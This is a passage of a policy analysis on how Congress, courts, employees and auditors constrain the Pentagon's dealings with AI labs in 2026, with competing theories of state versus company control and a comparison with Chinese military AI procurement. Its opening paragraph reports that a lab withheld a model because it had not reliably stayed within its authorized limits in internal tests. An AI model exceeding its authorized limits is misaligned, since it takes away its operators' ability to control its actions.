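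A training pause is an imperfect test because DoD keeps the models it already uses, so officials had little to lose immediately. Any private objection also would not appear in a company's announcement. Withholding a new model is a harder test, since DoD wants the latest ones. At the end of September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests. Hegseth's 30-day target gave DoD no claim to that model, because the 30 days start only when a lab decides to release one.

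## How Congress, employees and disclosure limit the government

The courts stopped some of the government's measures against Anthropic and upheld others. Outside the courts, Congress can change what DoD is allowed to do, employees and other companies can object, and reporters and auditors can try to find out what is happening.

### What Congress had already passed

Congress sets military policy mainly through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), one of the few large bills it passes every year. President Trump signed the fiscal 2026 act on December 18, 2025 (AI Law Wiki, *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*), three weeks before Hegseth ordered the "any lawful use" clause. The act contains nearly two dozen provisions on AI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026), many of them meant to speed up adoption.

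One provision now requires DoD to notify the defense committees within 30 days of a waiver of Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. The directive normally requires senior officials to approve such a weapon before formal development and again before use, but the Deputy Secretary can waive this for an "urgent military need". The notice must be unclassified and give the weapon, the reasons for the waiver and its expected duration, though DoD can add a classified annex. If Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board waived the directive's testing rules, Congress should hear about it within a month, but the military might already be using the weapon by then. Earlier acts require a briefing after any change to the directive and yearly reports on lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029.

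Congress also told DoD to develop a standard method for assessing its AI models by June 2027, when OpenAI's prototype agreement is due to end, and to apply it to major systems by January 2028. Congress set no minimum score. A system with fewer than 500 users a year doesn't count as major, and Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the most powerful systems may have very few users.

A third provision required DoD to set up a committee of senior officials by April 1, 2026, to prepare policy for advanced AI. As of June 30, no public document showed whether DoD had done so, although the law doesn't require an announcement. These provisions give Congress information about DoD's use of AI but don't limit what DoD can do to a supplier.

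### The power over money

DoD can't spend money that Congress hasn't provided, but this gives Congress little control over the labs' agreements. DoD initially committed less than $8 million in total to the four labs, which is easy to overlook in a budget of about $1 trillion. Blacklisting a supplier also requires almost no spending. Congress could still forbid DoD from using any funds for a particular purpose, or put pressure on officials until they comply. Field (2026) notes in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* that the Senate's latest defense bill restricts some officials' travel until they meet set objectives.

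Congress has more control over larger plans because they need more funding. The administration wants $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. That much computing power could make DoD less dependent on the labs' own data centers and bring it closer to directing development. The $46 billion is part of a $350 billion request that the administration hoped to pass through reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. But the House's budget resolution allows just $60 billion for defense through reconciliation, as Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports. That isn't enough for both the AI infrastructure and the $53.6 billion requested for drone production. By mid-November, Congress had neither rejected the infrastructure plan nor funded it through reconciliation.

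### The senators' letters

On March 23, 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Hegseth that his designation of Anthropic appeared to be retaliation (Senator Warren's office, 2026). She argued that DoD could instead have ended the contract or kept using Claude on unclassified systems. She asked for the evidence against Anthropic, the milder measures DoD had considered, any drafts of a plan to use the Defense Production Act against an AI company, and the full terms offered to Anthropic and OpenAI. She also asked whether DoD was using AI to analyze bulk data on Americans, and set an April 6 deadline for his response.

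Two days later, Mark Warner and five other Democratic senators wrote instead to the companies, including OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and xAI. In the letters, published by Warner's office (2026), they criticized Hegseth's January strategy for ignoring legal oversight and testing. They asked whether the companies had trained or tested their models for autonomous killing without human oversight, or for bulk surveillance of Americans. They also asked whether any contract restricted a company from telling Congress about misuse. The senators accepted that Congress is ultimately responsible for binding rules, but thought it reasonable for companies to set their own limits in the meantime.

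All seven senators were in the minority party, so none of them chaired a committee that could subpoena the answers. Some of the answers became public in other ways. Warren had asked if DoD planned to change Directive 3000.09, and on June 5 President Trump ordered the department to rewrite it. Judge Lin's August ruling showed that Hegseth's letters to Congress had not discussed milder measures against Anthropic. The Intercept obtained parts of the OpenAI agreement by suing. The senators put their objections on record, but Hegseth did not withdraw the designations or his "any lawful use" policy.

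### What Congress proposed in 2026

In March, Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, responded to the retaliation by proposing an amendment to the Defense Production Act. It would have stopped agencies from blacklisting a company for refusing to let its high-risk technology be used in ways that could harm Americans. The House Financial Services Committee rejected it 25 to 16. Its Republican chairman, French Hill, said that somebody will always object to some uses of defense purchases, and that this doesn't make the government's response punitive. He also worried about "undercutting all government authority", according to Nextgov's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote* (2026).

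Other Democrats wrote bills about what DoD may do with AI. The table gives their position on December 1, 2026.

| Proposal | Main content | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Liccardo amendment, March | No blacklisting of companies that refuse certain uses | Rejected in committee |
| Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, March | Bans on AI killing without human authorization, spying on Americans and launching nuclear weapons | Slotkin says the Senate committee's NDAA includes it |
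| Gillibrand's Secure and Accountable Military AI Act, June | Similar bans, plus one on nuclear targeting; notice to Congress of high-risk uses | Not passed |
| Coons–Reed bill, June | Human judgment, testing and a ban on AI nuclear launch | Main source of the Senate committee's text |
| Fiscal 2027 NDAA, Senate version | The Coons–Reed rules, with parts of other bills | Passed committee, not the Senate |
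| Fiscal 2027 NDAA, House version | DoD to update its own autonomous weapons policy | Passed the House |

The Senate text goes further than any AI limit that Congress passed for 2026. An autonomous weapon would have to let people supervise it and intervene, and keep records of how it selected targets. DoD would also have to log failures and near misses in a central repository. Republicans on the Senate Armed Services Committee accepted these rules into the bill's base text. In NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*, Senator Elissa Slotkin described their acceptance as a sign of bipartisan agreement.

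The Senate committee supported military use of AI. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, points out that it largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged DoD to "maximize uses" of the technology. The committee also assigned much of the testing to an office whose budget the administration had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

It is less clear how strictly the bill would limit surveillance. Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the bill would ban using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. Liang considers its protections less specific than those in the other Democratic senators' bills. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a broad ban can leave important terms undefined.

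A ban in law would help a lab more than the same ban in a contract. Once Congress makes a use illegal, an "any lawful use" clause no longer covers it, even for labs that accepted the clause without objecting. DoD couldn't avoid the ban by switching to a more willing supplier, and no lab would have to risk its business by asking for the ban.

The benefit would be smaller for weapons. OpenAI's limit on autonomous weapons depends on law or DoD policy requiring human control, and a statute could protect that requirement from the president's order to rewrite the directive. But the Senate text requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase taken from the directive. Basumallik and colleagues cite a congressional researcher's view that this phrase doesn't require manual control. Even if the text became law, a DoD lawyer could argue that OpenAI's limit didn't apply.

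According to BGR's *This New AI Bill Would Do More Than Just Ban Surveilling Americans*, DoD responded to Anthropic that DoD guidelines already prohibit mass surveillance with AI and autonomous decisions to kill. If so, a statute with the same prohibitions should add few restrictions now. It would mainly stop a later Secretary from lifting them without Congress.

None of this is law yet. The House passed its sparser version of the NDAA by 216 votes to 212 in July. In the Senate, a vote to begin debate failed 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes it needed. Staff of the two committees have since been negotiating a compromise. But *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by December 1 the main AI dispute over the bill was about chip exports to China. If Congress doesn't finish before January 3, 2027, both bills expire.

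### A new majority and an order to contractors

Democrats won both chambers in the November 3 midterm elections. From January they will chair the committees and control their subpoenas. Jack Reed, who co-wrote the Senate's AI rules, is in line to lead the Senate Armed Services Committee. His House counterpart, Adam Smith, plans to revive an investigations subcommittee and examine contracts awarded to private companies. But Democrats can't easily enact laws that President Trump opposes. They hold at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes.

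On November 20, the president signed an executive order requiring contractors to notify the White House of any congressional request about their work with the executive branch and to withhold communications that officials consider privileged. Executive privilege is the president's power to keep certain internal communications confidential. A contractor that disobeys could lose its contracts and its eligibility for new ones, though agencies must consider the right penalty in each case (Higham, 2026, *Trump tightens grip on information shared with Congress*).

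The White House argued that some congressional leaders were "harassing private companies" to get at confidential deliberations. Presidents of both parties have used executive privilege to resist Congress, but the Associated Press calls it "far from absolute" in *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). Disputes about it can take a long time to settle.

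If a House committee asked OpenAI for its emails with DoD about the "minimal refusal rates" clause, OpenAI would have to tell the White House. If officials then claimed privilege, the company might have to choose between defying Congress and endangering its federal contracts. SpaceX, which earns a fifth of its revenue from the government, would have even more reason to obey the White House. In March, Warner and his colleagues had asked whether individual contracts restricted what companies could tell Congress. The order imposes such a restriction on every contractor, and the government enforces it through its power as a buyer.

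### Employees and other companies

In April 2026, more than 600 Google employees published a letter asking their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to keep the company's AI out of classified work. According to the Los Angeles Times, they argued that because the work would be secret, Google's technology could cause serious harm without their knowing. Google signed its classified contract the same day. A similar protest in 2018 had led the company to give up Project Maven.

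The 2018 letter had several times as many signatures, which partly explains the difference. Employees in 2018 also had a particular project to oppose, while a contract for general use on a classified network gives them far fewer specifics to object to. Refusing also carried more risk by April 2026, because Google's managers had seen the government blacklist Anthropic and knew that OpenAI and xAI had already signed contracts for the same networks.

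Public criticism had more effect on OpenAI. Within three days of announcing its February agreement, the company persuaded DoD to add stronger wording on surveillance. This is the clearest case of outside pressure changing a lab's terms with DoD. It probably helped that DoD had just cut off Anthropic and needed a replacement.

Technology companies supported Anthropic after it sued, although any competitor that hoped to take over its defense business had a reason to stay quiet. DoD could use the same powers against any supplier, and trade associations for government contractors told Judge Lin that their members feared this. Their support was partly self-interested, which probably makes it more sincere.

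Outside groups can give a judge arguments and evidence, but the judge can reject them. Outside support didn't settle the matter for Anthropic, which won in California and lost in Washington. It also didn't stop eight companies from agreeing to DoD's terms in deals for "lawful operational use", which DoD announced on May 1 while both cases were still under way. DoD would have had a much harder problem if all eight had refused.

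### What outsiders and auditors can see

DoD volunteered little about its agreements with the labs. In 2025, a defense official wouldn't tell DefenseScoop whether CDAO had placed any orders under them. The public learned the contract papers' contents more than a year after the awards, through The Intercept's freedom-of-information suit. There is no sign that DoD changed an agreement as a result.

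Government auditors can see more than reporters can because DoD's inspector general, its internal watchdog, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, both have staff with security clearances. But the law lets the Secretary of Defense stop an inspector general's audit to protect national security, as long as Congress is told. GAO's right to examine a company's records under a prototype agreement doesn't cover some companies new to defense work. The labs' fixed-amount agreements also give auditors less to examine, since DoD's payment doesn't depend on what the work cost. Auditors could still check whether the prototypes worked and whether DoD tested them properly.

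Classification can keep a lab's own managers from learning about misuse of its models. OpenAI's engineers with clearances may notice misuse, but they can't freely describe a secret operation to a manager who has no clearance. Warner and his colleagues asked the companies how they would handle this. Without a procedure for it, a lab with the right to end a contract over misuse might never learn that the misuse had happened.

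### The case against more checks

These checks can delay useful work along with dangerous work. Because Congress hadn't passed a full budget for fiscal 2027, DoD has been operating under a temporary law that generally prevents it from starting new programs before December 11. Notices and assessments also take time from people who could be testing or installing models. In the 2026 NDAA, Congress told DoD to weigh the security benefits of new rules for AI contractors against the harm from slowing development. Lawmakers also complain about delay, and Field finds them worried that DoD has underused the flexible buying powers they gave it.

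Supporters of DoD's position can also argue that voters already control the military through the president and Congress, so a few hundred Google employees should not overrule DoD. This is a fair objection to giving employees a veto. Employees can still decide whom to work for and try to persuade their employer. The objection doesn't apply to a statute, because if Congress banned a use of AI that DoD wanted, elected officials would still be controlling the military.

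Voters and legislators also need to know roughly what the military is doing. Much of that has to stay secret during a war, but a contract's rules on surveilling Americans could usually be published without revealing an operation. Voters have just elected a Congress that intends to ask for such information, but the administration has made it harder for Congress to get it from contractors.

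## Competing accounts of who directs whom

People who accept the same facts about DoD and the labs still disagree about which side is in charge. Some think the government is taking over frontier AI, and others think the companies are leading the government. A third group thinks control depends on who needs whom more at the time, and a fourth sees DoD as one more customer in a race between companies. All four views imply predictions that can be tested against events since 2024.

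### A takeover by the state

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made the best-known prediction of a government takeover of the labs in June 2024. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he forecast "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. The leading labs would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The researchers wouldn't necessarily work for the military. The labs might instead have a relationship with DoD like Boeing's, with "defense contracting or similar" bringing the labs, the cloud companies and the government into a joint venture. If he is right, DoD's 2025 agreements could be an early step toward a takeover, even though they look like ordinary purchases.

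Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, to decide future wars. He argued that no government would leave a private chief executive in command of such a weapon, and that a startup couldn't stop Chinese spies from stealing its models. He also worried that competing labs would rush through the most dangerous stage of development, while a single project could use some of its lead over China to work on safety. A government takeover of the labs might therefore reduce race pressure between American companies but increase it between countries.

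*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) compared the forecast with events up to May 21, 2026. Most of the predictions about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on course, unlike most of the political ones. The labs had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions, and the government had loosened export controls. By mid-November, the closest thing to the project Aschenbrenner forecast was the administration's $46 billion request for government-owned AI infrastructure, which Congress hadn't funded. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) had questioned the essay's assumptions about how soon AGI would arrive, but so far its political predictions have been less accurate than its technical ones.

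Aschenbrenner expected progress in AI to cause political change. The progress has largely come, but the government hasn't tried to take over the training of models, which is awkward for his account. He did warn that the government would act late, and his deadline hasn't passed. The US atomic bomb project also started slowly. After Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt about atomic weapons in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi got only $6,000 for his research, and the full-scale effort didn't begin until December 1941. However, the government would also have done little so far if no AI project were coming, so the analogy gives his prediction little support.

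A government takeover would affect the pace of AI far more than any DoD contract has. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimates that putting computing power under one organization would alone bring the growth of training runs forward by about a year. A full national project would cost less per year, as a share of the economy, than NASA did during the Apollo program. The president may have the legal power to start one. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* suggests that the Defense Production Act might let him control the distribution of the computing resources. Hegseth threatened Anthropic with that act to get different terms of use, not to control the company's training.

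Cheng and Katzke (2024), in *Soft Nationalization*, expected the government to gain control without a single unified project and mostly without ownership. They predicted that it would add policy measures one by one as its security worries grew, and they listed thirteen groups of measures, from closer monitoring of the labs to government shareholdings. They thought full nationalization was unlikely because Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion and had built their long-term plans around AI. A reader objected that these obstacles would matter little if the government became very afraid of superintelligence. One author replied that owning a lab is different from controlling it, and that the government probably wants control only over uses that affect national security.

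Events in 2026 fit this forecast much better than Aschenbrenner's. The government excluded a lab from military contracts, restricted sales of its models and ordered contractors to report questions from Congress, all without nationalizing anything. But control hasn't grown steadily. President Trump repealed his predecessor's order on sharing safety tests, the Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's models after 18 days, and a court set aside one of the two supply-chain designations. Cheng and Katzke also expected the government to limit what people could do with the models, whereas DoD mainly demanded that a lab remove its own limits.

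The idea of soft nationalization is so broad that almost any new rule for AI companies would seem to confirm it. Its proponents accept that the boundary between regulation and nationalization will blur. Banks and airlines follow detailed federal rules too, and few people would say the state has softly nationalized them.

### Companies that steer the state

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, thinks the influence runs the other way. Its *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the idea of a race with China "a critical asset" for American AI firms. The idea brings them government support, makes regulation look like an attack on the national interest, and helps them appear too important to fail. According to the institute, people acting for the industry have used the argument since the mid-2010s, including against a federal data protection law and a 2022 package of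 antitrust bills. It now also serves to justify subsidies, public investment and export rules that favor the leading firms.

The anthropologist Roberto González argued in a 2024 paper for Brown University's Costs of War project that the interests of big technology companies and venture capital investors were reshaping the military's traditional relationship with its suppliers. He thought talk of an AI arms race with China helped them win business.

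If this account is right, the companies should get both contracts and lighter rules, and in 2025 they got some of each. Some of their people also moved into government. The AI Now Institute points to Michael Kratsios, who left Scale AI to run the White House science office, and Jacob Helberg of Palantir, whom the president nominated for a senior economic post.

The labs' policy requests are a more direct test of AI Now's argument. In March 2025, when the White House was preparing its AI policy, OpenAI argued that national security required a broad right to train models on copyrighted material. Google asked for similar freedom. Copyright has little to do with the military, so OpenAI's appeal to security is good evidence for AI Now's argument. But Anthropic cited the race with China in its submission to ask for tighter controls on chip exports and more government testing of powerful models.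 Export controls might suit a company that buys chips and doesn't sell them, but government testing would subject it to more oversight.

In June 2025, the Army gave four technology executives part-time commissions as lieutenant colonels in a new reserve unit called Detachment 201. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI. The Army wanted their advice on adopting new technology. This created a conflict of interest, because Palantir and OpenAI were selling to DoD and Meta was developing headsets that it hoped to sell to the Army.

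Having an officer in the unit doesn't explain which companies won the prototype agreements, though. Meta had one and got no award, while Anthropic, Google and xAI had none and got the same terms as OpenAI. CDAO, which made the awards, isn't part of the Army. If the executives had any influence, it was probably over what officers thought they needed, which wouldn't appear in the contract records. The commissions could also give the Army influence over the executives, since lieutenant colonels take orders as well as give advice.

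In cases like these, it is hard to tell whether companies persuaded officials or officials already agreed with them. Officials who already wanted to beat China would have had reason to relax the rules without any lobbying. Disputes between the government and companies are better evidence of who directs whom. The Biden administration restricted chip exports despite strong objections from Nvidia and Oracle, and AI Now itself describes the race as a "double-edged sword" for such companies. DoD later won most of its argument about usage policies.

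Anthropic's experience is the hardest for this account to explain. In February 2025, Amodei cited the danger of authoritarian governments gaining military dominance through AI as a reason to speed up American leadership. A year later, DoD blacklisted his company. A lab can help convince officials that AI is vital to national security, but officials can then use the same argument to demand control over the lab's product.

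Companies may still steer the state without winning disputes, for example through the labs' risk forecasts for DoD. The AI Now Institute quotes its chief scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, as saying that these forecasts let the labs "take over the arbitration of risk determinations". DoD can reject the forecasts, but an official with no other source of information about an unreleased model will probably rely on them.

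### Two sides that need each other

*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) explains how a supplier can gain power over a military without intending to. A lab may train its model to refuse certain requests, or change the model's behavior in an update. Once staff have built their work around the model, the lab gains leverage simply because it could withdraw it. Officers may be unable to find out why the model refused a request, and they may gradually adjust their habits to suit what the model does well.

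Wei and Shu's remedy is to make every model replaceable. The military would own the software that assigns tasks to models, records the results and requires human approval before anyone acts on them. This software would also convert each model's answers into a common format, so that changing suppliers wouldn't disrupt the systems that use those answers. Their test for buyers is whether the mission can continue if one supplier changes its policy, withdraws its service or fails certification. DoD would have struggled to pass this test in February 2026, when it had no replacement for Claude ready on its classified networks.

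The paper is conceptual, reports no experiments, and promotes a design whose inner workings its authors keep secret. Even so, DoD has followed a similar strategy by ordering modular systems and approving eight companies for classified work. If bargaining power decides who is in control, labs should lose influence as switching between them gets easier, unless a lab has a model DoD can't get elsewhere, as Anthropic had with Mythos.

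SpaceX and DoD depend on each other too much to want a long dispute about Grok, which may be one reason xAI's negotiations have been much quieter than Anthropic's.

The timing of the blacklisting is harder to explain. Anthropic was then extremely hard to replace, and DoD needed seven months to move its work elsewhere. A buyer in that position would normally give way, or at least wait until the replacement was running. Hegseth may have underestimated how long the switch would take. He may also have thought a few difficult months were worth it to show the other labs that DoD wouldn't accept such limits.

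He also had powers that ordinary buyers lack, such as the supply-chain designations. These powers are why DoD could act as if it had the stronger position when it arguably didn't, and an account based only on who can replace whom omits them.

### An ordinary customer

If DoD is an ordinary customer, the labs would train much the same models at about the same time without it. The tiny share of their revenue that comes from defense supports this view, as do the labs' decisions to pause training in 2026.

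Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, comes close to this account. Writing days after DoD designated Anthropic, he argued that the government's action "confirmed" changes already under way in the AI industry. He thought market forces had weakened the labs because free open-weight models could match their models on most tasks. In January 2025, for example, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model comparable to OpenAI's o1 at a reported training cost of under $6 million. Grogan also thought investors were turning from companies that train models to companies that build products with them.

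His commercial forecast looks wrong, since Anthropic's sales rose sharply in 2026. But that growth came during a dispute with DoD, which supports the argument that commercial customers matter more to a lab than the department does.

Grogan expects governments to stop being ordinary customers and bring AI under their authority, as they have with other technologies that have military uses. He also predicts that AI will split permanently into commercial and classified branches with different data and rules, and that outsiders won't be able to measure the classified branch's abilities. There is little public evidence of such a split yet.

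Anyone who holds the ordinary-customer view without Grogan's qualification has to explain the boycott Hegseth announced, since an ordinary customer, such as a bank, can't order other companies to stop buying from a supplier whose terms it dislikes. A defender could reply that Anthropic came through the boycott, but that was partly because of a judge and not only because of the market.

### How the Chinese military buys AI

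China is the usual example of a state that directs its technology companies. Its policy of military-civil fusion aims to connect the civilian and defense industries so that the People's Liberation Army can draw on both. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) traces the policy to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged state-owned arms makers to produce civilian goods as well. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it central to his defense policy. One aim of military-civil fusion is to let private companies compete for military contracts that state-owned companies used to dominate.

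The three researchers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. They found 1,560 winners and looked closely at the 338 that had won at least two contracts. They call companies that report no state ownership "nontraditional vendors."

| Type of supplier | Repeat winners | Known contract value | Share of known value | Average contract |
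|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | $242.9 million | 63% | $747,340 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | $100.8 million | 26% | $170,048 |
| Research institutions | 55 | $43.4 million | 11% | $161,438 |

Nontraditional vendors made up 72% of the repeat winners of PLA contracts and won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups. But state-owned companies got most of the money, and eleven of the fifteen most successful suppliers were either state-owned or research institutions with defense ties. The PLA has opened its market to newcomers but kept its old suppliers, much as DoD still spends far more on Lockheed Martin than on OpenAI.

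These figures cover only public notices, more than a quarter of which give no price. Some of the nontraditional vendors almost certainly have hidden ties to the state. McFaul and colleagues also count drones, robots and virtual reality as AI, so their total of $535.5 million for the priced contracts can't be compared directly with DoD's spending on language models.

The data also suggest that the PLA chooses among competing vendors. Nontraditional vendors won 61% of the contracts on which they were listed as bidders, and state-owned companies won 63%. The true success rates are probably lower, because the notices list only the three most competitive bids. Still, the PLA would have little reason to publish competing bids if it simply assigned work to its favorites.

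The leading nontraditional vendors were iFlytek Digital, which has close ties to a speech-recognition company; PIESAT, which works with satellite data; and the drone maker JOUAV. These companies resemble Palantir and Anduril more than OpenAI. DeepSeek is the better comparison for the American labs. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, dozens of PLA procurement documents over six months in 2025 asked for tools based on DeepSeek's models, and defense companies won contracts to build AI tools for the military. Reuters counted a dozen tenders that year that indicated use of DeepSeek, but only one that mentioned Qwen, Alibaba's rival model (Taipei Times, 2025).

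These documents are weak evidence that DeepSeek works for the PLA. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so a defense company can build on them without DeepSeek's help, as Lockheed Martin built on Llama. DeepSeek didn't respond to Reuters' questions.

### What a US lab can do that a Chinese lab can't

Anthropic publicly refused the US military's terms, sued in two courts, won in one, and went on to a record share sale. No Chinese lab has publicly done anything similar. A Chinese company may be able to delay or quietly turn down military work, but outsiders would probably not hear about it.

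Chinese law gives such a company little support. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organizations and citizens to assist intelligence work, and the National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 lets the state requisition civilian resources once it has ordered a mobilization. The intelligence law doesn't directly oblige DeepSeek to build software for the army. But a company that wanted to test the law's limits would have to go to courts that answer to the Communist Party, without an opposition party to take up its case or a free press to report it.

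The US government can also legally compel companies, including through the Defense Production Act. The greater difference from China is that judges, reporters and public criticism can hinder the US government, as they did in 2026. A Chinese lab cannot rely on such help.

Outside a courtroom, the US and Chinese systems are more alike. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* reports that China uses subsidies and tax incentives to persuade civilian technology companies to adapt their products for the military. According to McFaul and colleagues, a public PLA contract can also help a company win later work that isn't open to everyone. A prototype agreement can do the same for a US lab. The Decoder also points out that some Chinese methods mirror American programs, including Replicator, DoD's effort to acquire large numbers of cheap drones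 quickly.

Recent decisions in Washington, including the appeals court's ruling against Anthropic and the president's November order to contractors, have narrowed the difference further. In June 2026, DoD added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of companies that support the Chinese military, as Asia Times noted. It had already excluded an American lab from its supply chain for refusing some of the US military's demands.
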